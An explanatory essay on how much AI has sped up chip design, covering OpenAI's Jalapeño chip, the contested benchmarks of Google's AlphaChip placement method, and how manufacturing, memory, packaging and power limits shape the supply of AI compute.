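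The length of the project depends on where one starts counting. OpenAI's engineers told a conference that the nine months began with the first hardware description code, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). They also said they had an architecture concept in late 2024, about a year before tape-out. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. A custom chip usually takes a year and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. If the usual figure includes early planning, OpenAI saved between two and eight months, much less than the nine-month figure suggests.

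AI was only one reason for the short schedule. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's experience and close work between its own hardware and software engineers, and Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom could reuse circuits it already had. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but also say that OpenAI spent a lot of money, made pragmatic choices and had a very good team. Without a similar project that didn't use AI, nobody can say how many of the saved months are due to AI.

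OpenAI has been more specific about the circuits. Measured by power, performance and area, AI improved on human designs by 56% for one kind of multiplier, 21% for a circuit that multiplies and adds very short numbers, and 10% for one that keeps running totals. The larger units that contain such circuits shrank by 8% to 10%. If those units take up half of the chip, the whole chip shrinks by 4% or 5%, which is useful but much less than the 56% for the multiplier. Shan and colleagues mention that OpenAI compared timing and power with the "initial blocks". If the human designs were first versions, engineers would probably have made some of the gains themselves with more time.

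OpenAI also used agents for verification, the stage where they could save the most time. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that, according to OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, engineers start hundreds of agents to verify circuits, fix timing problems and reduce area. Ho added that using agents this way is much less straightforward than having one write software. OpenAI has not said how much verification time the agents saved.

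Shan and colleagues watched the first chips run several large models in OpenAI's laboratory. A revised version that does about 25% more work per watt was already at the factory. Jalapeño's tape-out was in November 2025, so OpenAI designed it before most of the year's advances in coding agents. OpenAI's second chip, now well into development, should be a better test of what current models can do.

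## Did Google's AI lay out chips better than engineers?

Google has used AI to lay out parts of its own AI chips since 2020, so its layout system, AlphaChip, has a longer record than anything OpenAI used on Jalapeño. People still disagree about how good AlphaChip is, partly because they confuse three claims: that Google used it in real chips, that it beat the best alternatives, and that it reduced the time needed to make a chip. There is good evidence that Google used it in real chips. The evidence that it beat the alternatives comes almost entirely from Google, and outside tests contradict it. Google has published hardly anything about how much sooner a chip was ready.

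### How AlphaChip places blocks

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, 2021) published the method in *Nature*, and Google named it AlphaChip in 2024. It works on one section of a chip at a time, such as a memory controller. A big chip has dozens of sections, and each can contain millions of standard cells and a few hundred larger components, mostly memories, which are called blocks here (Google uses "block" for a whole section). The cells are so small that ordinary software can place them well once the blocks are in position, so AlphaChip mainly places the blocks. The number of possible layouts is still huge. There are more than 10^2,500 ways to arrange 1,000 items on a grid of 1,000 squares, while the board game Go has about 10^360 positions.

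The method has five steps:

1. Software turns the section into a graph, in which the points are components and the lines are the connections between them. It merges the millions of cells into a few thousand clusters to keep the graph small.
2. It divides the surface into a grid, usually of about 30 rows and 30 columns.
3. A neural network reads the graph and places the blocks one at a time, starting with the largest. For each block it gives every square a probability, and a filter rules out squares that would become too full.
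4. Once the last block is in place, a simple program places the clusters of cells. It treats the connections as springs that pull components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart.
5. The software scores the layout, and the network adjusts so that choices which led to high scores become more likely. Then it starts again with an empty grid.

The score, or reward, is

$$R = -(W + 0.01\,C + 0.01\,D)$$

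*W* is the estimated length of wire, *C* is how crowded the wiring is in the busiest tenth of the squares, and *D* is how densely the components are packed. The software estimates the wire length for one connection by drawing the smallest rectangle around the components it joins and adding the rectangle's width to its height. If a connection joins components at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7.

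The network has to learn from this rough score because it needs tens of thousands of practice layouts, and real design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one. The score leaves out timing, which is whether signals arrive when they should. Mirhoseini and colleagues relied on the fact that shorter wires tend to improve timing and power consumption.

The network also gets no score until it has placed the last block, which makes it hard to learn which of a few hundred moves were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists this slow learning among AlphaChip's weaknesses. Google addresses it by pre-training the network. The network practises for 48 hours on 20 sections from Google's AI chips (TPUs), then works on the new section for up to six hours. Much of the later argument is about pre-training.

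### The results in *Nature*

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU sections that it had not trained on. They compared its layouts with the ones Google's engineers had improved over several months for the previous TPU, and with layouts by RePlAce, a free academic program. The table gives wire length in metres. Lateness is how far behind schedule the slowest signal arrives, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

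| Section | Wire: AlphaChip | Wire: engineers | Wire: RePlAce | Lateness: AlphaChip | Lateness: engineers | Lateness: RePlAce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 84 | 136 | 374 |
| 2 | 59.1 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 59 | 75 | 97 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 11 | 18 | 193 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 27.4 | 52 | 58 | 58 |
| 5 | 36.6 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 68 | 107 | 156 |

AlphaChip's layouts used about 2% less wire than the engineers' on average, and its slowest signal was less late in all five sections. But the total lateness of all its signals was worse in three sections, and its power consumption was higher in two. These results suggest that AlphaChip's layouts were about as good as the engineers', perhaps slightly better. AlphaChip was also much faster, taking less than six hours per layout.

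RePlAce used the least wire in three sections and ran in under an hour, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged three of its layouts unusable because signals arrived too late or the wiring was too crowded. They had not switched on the part of RePlAce that improves timing, so the results do not show its best performance.

### Use in real chips

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that 10 AlphaChip layouts went into the TPU v5e, 15 into the v5p, 25 into the next generation, Trillium, and 7 into Axion, a general-purpose processor. They write that AlphaChip's lead over the engineers grew with each TPU generation. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the release of a pre-trained model in September 2024 and quoted the chip company MediaTek, which had extended the method for its own chips. By October 2026, AlphaChip had been used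 in four TPU generations, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026).

The best-known critic, the chip design researcher Igor Markov, doesn't deny that Google used AlphaChip. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024), he suggests that Google may have been "dogfooding", or using its own product even though better ones existed. A mediocre layout would do little harm in sections of a chip that don't limit its speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project and matters far more to Google than a research paper. They say it took a long time to persuade the TPU team to trust AlphaChip, even after it was beating the engineers on the usual measures.

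Google's reply is convincing evidence that the layouts were good enough for a leading chip. A company might try a weak tool once, but it would be unlikely to use it for more of the chip in each generation. The reply doesn't show that the layouts were the best available, since Google would also gain from a tool that merely matched its engineers and freed them for other work.

### Two early studies that favoured older methods

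Critics mostly compare AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s in which a computer starts with a rough layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two blocks. It keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally keeps one that makes it worse, so it doesn't get stuck with a layout that no single change can improve.

The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip beat annealing. Another group at Google thought that version of annealing was needlessly weak, so they gave it two more kinds of move and a better starting layout. Their unpublished manuscript, "Stronger Baselines", compared both methods on 20 TPU sections and 17 public circuits with equal computing time. By Markov's account, annealing usually got better scores, and in less time. AlphaChip was about 20% worse on estimated wire length for the public circuits, and pre-training made little difference.

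Google declined to publish the manuscript. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found that its experiments did not support its conclusions. They also gave the committee short scripts that produced much better AlphaChip results, good enough to beat the improved annealing. Markov was a co-author of the manuscript and works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and colleagues complain that the article in *Communications of the ACM* discloses neither fact. Outsiders can't check who is right about the TPU sections, because Google keeps those designs secret. Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, another of the manuscript's authors, in March 2022. In July 2023, a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss his lawsuit over the firing, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023).

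The first full test outside Google came from the University of California, San Diego. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023) started from code that Google had released in January 2022. Two parts, the scoring function and the program that places the cells, were available only in compiled form, so the team reverse-engineered and rewrote them. They then laid out three open processor designs, each for two manufacturing processes. A human designer from IBM, a commercial tool from Cadence, and annealing all outperformed AlphaChip.

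Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that placing the blocks took 32.31 hours with Google's code, 12.5 hours with annealing and three minutes with Cadence's tool. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University used the San Diego results to compare estimated wire lengths across 18 chip designs. On average, Google's method needed 35% more wire than RePlAce, and annealing needed 17% more. The San Diego team was not entirely neutral, since Andrew Kahng was also the senior author of RePlAce.

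### Google's objections, and a second test

Goldie and colleagues argue that the 2023 study did not test AlphaChip. They mainly object that it skipped pre-training, which they compare to judging the Go program AlphaGo before it had seen a game. On Ariane, one of the open processors in the study, they had found that a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. They also object that the study used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested designs for old manufacturing processes, where wiring becomes crowded in different ways.

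The San Diego team replied that Google had said in its own instructions that training from scratch gave comparable or better results, and that Google had not yet released a pre-trained model. That explains the team's choice, but Google's objections were still good reasons to doubt the result. The team therefore repeated the test with Google's new model. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) describes the new set-up, which differed from the old one on most of the disputed points.

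| | *Nature*, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 TPU sections | none | Google's released model |
| Programs collecting practice layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics chips for training | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Manufacturing process | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

They still used less hardware than Google, but they trained for twice as many rounds as Google suggests. Google researchers had written that extra collecting programs speed up training without improving the result. To check their setup, the team ran AlphaChip on the one design that Google has released, a 7 nm version of Ariane, and got a better score than Google's own reference run, so the setup was probably correct.

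The next table gives the wire length in metres for four 7 nm layouts. The first two rows are estimates because Google's file lacks the information needed for complete wiring.

| Design | AlphaChip | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Ariane (133 blocks) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Four copies of it (532 blocks) | 3.89 | 3.42 | 3.73 | 3.05 | 3.83 |
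| Ariane, academic process (133 blocks) | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot (220 blocks) | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.72 | 6.10 | 6.52 |

AlphaChip's layouts needed 20% to 45% more wire than those from Cadence's tool, and annealing needed 12% to 18% less wire than AlphaChip. AlphaChip clearly beat the engineers on one design, clearly lost to them on BlackParrot and nearly tied with them on the other two. AlphaChip took 36 to 189 hours on these designs, while annealing took about 10 or 11 hours without any graphics chips and Cadence's tool never took more than 40 minutes. For a 45 nm version of BlackParrot, the team converted all the hardware use into ordinary processor time and got 21,507 hours for AlphaChip, 896 for annealing and fewer than 3 for Cadence.

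AlphaChip did better on timing. In most of the nine combinations of design and process in the main comparison, its signals were less late in total than annealing's. But when the team trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same design, the total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. With that much variation, the timing differences in *Nature*'s five sections could easily be due to chance.

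The noise probably comes from the rough score, which doesn't include timing. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts by this score and by measurements made after the wiring was complete. The agreement between the rankings was 0.40 for wire length, 0.09 for total lateness and 0.05 for the slowest signal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. In response to a similar finding in 2023, Goldie and colleagues had argued that a weak link is normal in machine learning. Language models, for example, learn from the crude task of predicting the next word. This is a fair defence of using a rough score, but not of poor final layouts.

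Pre-training mattered, though less than Google had suggested. A model trained from scratch failed completely on the design with 532 blocks, while Google's pre-trained model produced a good layout. On the smaller Ariane designs, both models took about the same time to reach a good score. Even with pre-training, AlphaChip did worse than annealing on most designs, so the lack of pre-training does not explain the 2023 results.

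The second test has limits too. It uses public chip designs, whereas the released model had been trained on TPU sections. It also leaves out DREAMPlace, the newer cell-placement program that Google now recommends, because the team wanted to test the method published in *Nature*. The version Google uses today may be better than the one tested.

### Starting positions, secret data and *Nature*'s review

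Google was probably right about one of the most damaging accusations. Before AlphaChip starts, Google's code groups the cells into clusters, and it used rough positions from commercial Synopsys software to balance them. The *Nature* paper did not mention this. Markov argues that AlphaChip therefore had help from the kind of tool Google claimed it beat, and cites the 2023 study, in which these positions improved important measures by 7% to 10%.

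Goldie and colleagues answer that the positions are never an input to the network. They say the 2023 study created useless clusters by piling all the components into one corner, when it could have skipped the balancing step. When they skipped it themselves on one TPU section, the wire length hardly changed. A reader of *Communications of the ACM* objected that this section was small and sparsely filled, so even a poor method might have done well on it. But Cheng and colleagues repeated their test in 2025 with the newer code, and their 7 nm Ariane layout needed 5% less wire without the starting positions than with them. Google should have disclosed the step, but it doesn't seem to explain AlphaChip's results.

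The critics have the better case on missing data. Google says its code is fully open and that a second team at the company reproduced the *Nature* results before the release. But nobody outside Google can repeat the main comparison, because it depends on secret TPU designs, and Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction as of November 2025. Goldie and colleagues similarly complained that they had asked the San Diego team more than ten times for the processed circuit files behind the 2023 results and had not received them. The San Diego team says that all the data for its new study are public, and other researchers have reproduced its annealing results.

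Google's best evidence that AlphaChip beats commercial tools is a blind test from May 2020, which Goldie and colleagues describe in a footnote. For each of 20 TPU sections, the engineer responsible ranked several layouts without knowing where they came from, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also came first more often than the human experts did. This test was better designed than the comparison in *Nature*, but Google ran it itself and says its licences forbid publishing comparisons with the commercial tools.

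*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 and had it reviewed again. A commentary published with the paper was retracted by its author. A year later the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the original team. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". This counts against the accusations of fraud in Markov's article, which Goldie and colleagues say have no evidence behind them. It doesn't settle whether AlphaChip is better than other tools, and the addendum's only new comparison was the one about starting positions.

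The blind test and the San Diego results could both be right, because AlphaChip practises on TPU sections and later TPUs contain similar ones. Markov points to follow-up work at Google in which practice on earlier versions of the same design improved the layouts, while practice on varied TPU sections only made training faster. A company that revises similar chips every year or two could therefore get good results from such a system even if it did poorly on unfamiliar processors. According to the internal manuscript, annealing won on TPU sections too, which is evidence against this explanation, but Google disputes the manuscript's numbers. AlphaChip may have beaten the best alternatives on TPUs in 2020, though only Google can check, and it has not beaten them on public designs.

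### How much time did it save?

Google's estimates of how long the work takes by hand vary. *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) gave several weeks, and the *Nature* paper a year later gave months. Markov objects that Google didn't break down either the engineers' time or the savings. Months of work on a layout can include waiting for software or redoing the layout after a circuit change, and AlphaChip would shorten only part of that. The six-hour figure also leaves out the 48 hours of pre-training, though this matters little if Google reuses the trained network for many sections.

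The engineers who laid out the San Diego test designs took less than 12 hours for each. A real TPU section has to meet much stricter requirements, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that placing the blocks once takes up a small part of those months.

The *Nature* paper said the method could save thousands of hours of human effort per TPU generation. As with Nvidia's NVCell, that is a small share of the labour in a large project. For example, 5,000 hours would be less than 1% of the work done by 200 people over two years. The effect on the schedule could be larger. Google DeepMind says AlphaChip has sped up the design cycle, but it gives no figure, and there is no comparison of schedules for TPUs designed with and without it.

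Even if AlphaChip does save time over manual work, Cadence's tool would too, because it takes minutes. Mirhoseini and colleagues also suggested that if a layout takes only hours, architects can try many more ideas for a chip before they choose one. Mirhoseini and colleagues gave no example, but this could lead to a better chip even if the chip arrived no sooner.

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $300 million to develop AI that designs chips. Its AI lays out a whole chip at once instead of section by section. According to Infobae, Goldie told a conference in October 2026 that companies could afford custom chips for many more uses if a chip took a week to design. To design a chip that quickly, AI would also have to make verification much faster.

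## Does faster chip design bring faster hardware?

A chip designed in a week would still take more than a year to reach users. How much AI can speed up hardware therefore depends on how long chips take to manufacture, test and install, and on whether factories have spare capacity.

### From tape-out to a running data centre

At tape-out, the designer of a leading AI chip nearly always sends the design to the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits on slices of silicon called wafers, then cuts the wafers into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the dies and the memory on a shared base. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about eight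 weeks before.

A company doesn't order large numbers of a new chip until it has tested the first ones. OpenAI published its first results for Jalapeño nine months after tape-out.

The finished chips then have to be installed in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track the construction of a large one in China. Its buildings took about two years on average from the start of the outer shell to nearly full operation, and Epoch allows three months for fitting the servers once a building is complete. Construction can go on while engineers design the chip, so only those last three months have to come after the chips arrive.

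The table combines these durations into a rough schedule. It uses 18 months for design, which is the lower end of the usual range for a custom chip.

| Stage | Usual time (months) | With design time halved |
|---|---|---|
| Design, up to tape-out | 18 | 9 |
| Making and testing the first chips | 9 | 9 |
| Volume production and packaging | 4 | 4 |
| Fitting the servers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 25 |

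Halving the design time brings the chip into use nine months sooner, which makes the whole process 1.36 times as fast. The owner would also have to start constructing the building in month 1 instead of month 10, or the chips would arrive before it was ready. Even with instant design, the process would still take 16 months.

### How much more compute would that bring?

Getting a new chip nine months sooner adds less to the world's supply of compute than it might seem, because factories would otherwise spend those months making the old chip. The gain is only the difference in compute between the new chips and the old ones they replace.

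According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so it doubles about every nine months. If that continues, total installed capacity will eventually double at the same pace. Suppose capacity is 100 units today and would reach 200 in nine months with the old designs. If a company with a fifth of the market gets its new chip nine months early, and the chip does 50% more work with the same silicon, packaging and memory, the company adds 30 units instead of 20. Total capacity then reaches 210 units, 5% more than with the old designs. Without the early chip, the world would have reached 210 units 19 days later.

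If every company got such a chip nine months early, the total would be 250, about three months ahead of schedule. If later chips also came nine months early, hardware would stay ahead of schedule, but the lead would not grow. For hardware to improve faster, new generations would have to come more often or bring larger gains. Shorter design times don't guarantee either, since companies already work on several generations at once.

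A single laboratory can get more compute by spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing four-fold a year, much faster than the world's supply. Anthropic is getting a larger share of the chips, which doesn't require a better chip design, but the laboratories can't all increase their shares at once.

### What limits supply in 2026

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes production as a chain that grows only as fast as its slowest link. As a formula, the compute *K* that comes into use in a year is

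$$K = f \times \min\left(\frac{W}{w},\ \frac{P}{p},\ \frac{M}{m},\ \frac{E}{e}\right)$$

*W*, *P*, *M* and *E* are the available wafers, packaging, memory and electricity. The lowercase letters are the amounts of each that one chip needs, except *f*, which is the chip's computing power. A design that raises *f* without using more of any input always helps, but a design that just needs less of one input helps only if that input is the scarce one.

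In 2025 the scarce inputs were packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies. So smaller circuits, the kind of improvement AI has been best at, would not have let TSMC ship more AI chips that year. They could still have helped if the designers had used the saved space for more arithmetic units.

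Suppliers have expanded quickly. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it could still hardly meet demand despite large expansions every year (NOWnews, *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展*, 2026).

Chip factories take longer to add. TSMC had nearly 20 under construction in October (周, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, 2026), and it planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion and equipment in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The building for its second Arizona factory was already standing, but TSMC did not expect to start production there until the third quarter of 2027 because it still had to install the machines.

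Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most complex of those machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the company will raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and again in 2028 but still won't meet demand in either year. ASML broke ground on a large new site in September 2026, and the first phase will be ready in 2029.

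Two increases of 30% compound to 69%, whereas AI compute at its recent pace would grow more than sixfold in two years. Both can be true because new machines add to those already in use, ASML is also upgrading old ones, and each generation of chips does more. AI chips can also take over factory capacity from phones and other products, since they accounted for only about an eighth of advanced dies in 2025. But none of these workarounds can continue indefinitely.

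People disagree about whether there will be enough electricity for new chips. Leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so if the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold in a year, the electricity that new chips need still grows about 1.8-fold. Heffernan (2026), in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be 49 gigawatts short by 2028, about as much as 50 of today's largest sites use. According to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026), TSMC sent staff to the United States to look at data centres and their power supply, and Wei said the cloud companies were ready. TSMC would lose a lot of money if it built factories for chips that customers couldn't power, so its check deserves some weight. But it looked at customers' current plans, and the shortfall is a forecast for 2028.

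### Plenty of electricity and too few chips

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has enough electricity but limited computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had the capacity of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, for two reasons. Its computers can draw about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which is 5.6 times the 170 megawatts that Horinger's can draw. It also gets about 2.6 times as much computing out of each megawatt.

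These figures are estimates based partly on satellite images. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch used the images to measure the cooling equipment, worked out how much heat it could remove, and estimated electricity use from that. It then estimated the number and type of chips from Huawei's sales. Epoch could roughly check the power figure against the substation and the backup generators, but the chip count is harder to check.

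Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, because its energy is cheap. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China can't make enough chips to do this. Horinger has about 113,000 Huawei chips, so matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.6 million, but ChinaTalk estimates China's total output of chips for advanced AI at roughly a million.

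Huawei has chip designers but lacks memory and access to the best factories, because American export controls keep it away from TSMC. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, a combined advantage of about 100 times. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking circuits vertically, which fits more transistors into the same area, but the first AI chip built this way won't arrive until 2030. Better design can therefore partly make up for a worse factory, though Huawei will need years to do it.

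### How much of the past gain came from design

The best argument for design is that it has produced most of the improvement in AI chips so far. Bill Dally said in a 2023 talk that Nvidia's chips had become about a thousand times as fast at running neural networks in ten years, and he split the gain into four factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 4.0 |
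| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Skipping zeros in the network | 2 | 1.0 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| All four multiplied | 1,000 | 10.0 |

Shorter numbers help because they take much less work to multiply. Long multiplication of two 32-digit binary numbers takes 1,024 one-digit products, while two 8-digit numbers take 64. The second factor comes from specialised units that multiply small tables of numbers in one go. A chip uses energy to fetch every instruction, so it saves energy if each instruction does more arithmetic. By this count, smaller transistors account for only 1.3 of the ten doublings.

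The factories contributed more than that suggests. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, while its best chip of ten years earlier had about 7 billion. Without smaller transistors, the H100 would not have had room for so many specialised units. The factor for skipping zeros also applies only to networks in which half the stored numbers are zero, and many networks don't meet that condition. Still, design mattered a great deal, because the same transistors arranged as in the old chip would have done far less.

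The largest factor was the switch to shorter numbers. Epoch AI writes that common number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. Without the sixteenfold gain from shorter numbers, Nvidia's chips would have become about 63 times as fast over the decade, or 1.5 times as fast each year instead of twice as fast.

Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as its P100 did in 2016, but it did 17 times as much computation per dollar, a doubling about every year and a half. Epoch reports a slower general trend, with a doubling every 2.5 years. The H100 probably did better because Nvidia's chips gained both shorter number formats and specialised units in those six years.

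Recent sales also show an effect of design. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, although most of the growth came from making more chips. Epoch also found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The measure for agents includes memory and the links between chips, while raw computing power covers only arithmetic speed. Chips can evidently become much better at a particular job without doing arithmetic much faster.

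But people chose the number formats and invented the specialised units. These were architectural decisions, which people also kept for themselves on Jalapeño. AI's measured successes are in smaller circuits and in layout, where a good result changes the whole chip by a few percent. To repeat the gains in Dally's list, AI will have to get good at deciding what a chip should do.

### Chips for one kind of model

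Cheap design could also help by making it worthwhile to build chips for a single type of neural network. In the 2021 debate, one engineer argued that if a new type of network replaced today's, AI could have hardware ready for it less than a year later. The engineer estimated that the move from ordinary processors to AI chips had already brought a 100- to 400-fold gain, and that a circuit made for exactly one task could bring another factor of 100 or more. For example, an ordinary processor using the most basic sorting method makes about 500,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 items. A circuit with a comparing unit between each pair of neighbouring items can do many comparisons at once and finish in about 1,000 steps.

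The same engineer admitted that starting from a chip that already suits the task, as current AI chips do, leaves less room for improvement. A fixed circuit also has to stay useful long enough. In the schedule above, 16 months pass between tape-out and use even if the design takes no time, and the owner then wants to use the chip for years. Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Anyone who builds a chip that can run only one type of network is therefore betting that this type will still be in use five years later.

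Faster design makes a specialized chip a safer bet, because the designers can wait longer before deciding what to build. It doesn't ease the shortages of packaging and memory, though. A specialized chip needs both, and if it turns out to be useless, the company has wasted supplies that another chip could have used.

A chip engineer in the same debate doubted that faster layout would lead to more frequent releases. The engineer said that verification, not layout, held up chips, and that companies would use any time they saved to try more circuit ideas. The industry and its customers were also used to a new product every year or two. The engineer thought that cutting verification from 12 months to 11 would not speed up releases, because the team would spend the extra month on more simulations or a better design, but that cutting it to six months might be worth paying for.

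Part of this reply is still accurate. Verification still takes about half of project time, and the engineer's guess that hardware would get about twice as good in three years is close to the trend in performance per dollar. The point about customers is weaker for AI than for phones. OpenAI and Google design chips for their own data centres, so they don't have to wait for the next shopping season. OpenAI had a revised Jalapeño at the factory before the first version was in wide use.

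### The hardware loop

Forethought's researchers divide the hardware loop into two. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, so each factory produces more compute. In the chip production loop, AI and robots help build more factories, machines and power plants. The production loop would come later because it needs physical labour and a lot of construction.

Returns to research, *r*, apply to hardware as well as software. Suppose that AI does all the research on both, that spending on chips stays the same, and that the returns are *r*ₛ for software efficiency and *r*ₕ for chip performance per dollar. The number of AI researchers that the chips can run depends on both, so cumulative research effort *Q* grows as

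$$\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto Q^{\,r_s + r_h}$$

Progress speeds up if the returns to software and hardware add up to more than 1. Hardware could therefore sustain an acceleration that would fade with software alone.

The returns to semiconductor research have been high. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, found that the number of transistors on a chip had grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but that sustaining this rate took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Eighteenfold growth over four decades is about 7% a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an *r* of 5, well above Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 for software on a fixed set of chips.

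The figure of 5 is probably too high for the future. Over the same decades, companies built ever more expensive factories, which explain part of the progress, just as growing compute does for software. Transistors are also getting close to the size of atoms. And much semiconductor research consists of making things in a factory and measuring them, which AI researchers in a data centre can't do by themselves.

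High returns also don't help until the new chips are running, and the loops take very different times to turn.

| Loop | What has to happen | Time for one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve a model or train a new one | Weeks to months |
| Chip technology | Design, test, make and install a chip | 34 months, or 16 with instant design |
| Chip production | Build and equip a factory, then make and install chips | About two years or more |

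The last figure comes from TSMC's plans. In October 2026 it announced another factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production to start in the first half of 2028. Packaging and installing the chips will then take several months. If ASML has to expand first, the turn takes several years.

With software returns of 1.5 and a first doubling in 30 days, software efficiency would double five times in 100 days. TSMC takes slightly longer than that to turn one set of finished dies into chips ready for shipment. A strong software loop would therefore double efficiency several times before any chip it helped to design was in use. The hardware loop matters most if the software loop is weak, because progress would then last for years and depend on a growing supply of compute.

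So far, the feedback loop between AI and chip production seems to work through funding. Demand for AI pays for TSMC's factories and ASML's new site, but there is little sign yet that AI is making their construction faster.

### Hardware against a 13-fold fall in cost

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the price of computing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

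If hardware performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it rises 32% a year. Better chips alone would then lower the cost of a task from a dollar today to 76 cents next year. At the pace of decline Roodman and Bye found, the task would cost 8 cents. Better chips therefore explain only a small part of the fall, and all other factors combined make AI about ten times cheaper each year.

Not all of that tenfold gain comes from better software. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. One reader pointed out that AI companies also make losses, so investors may be paying part of the cost. Another thought that the cost of finished work would fall more slowly, because it includes failed attempts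 and the time people spend checking.

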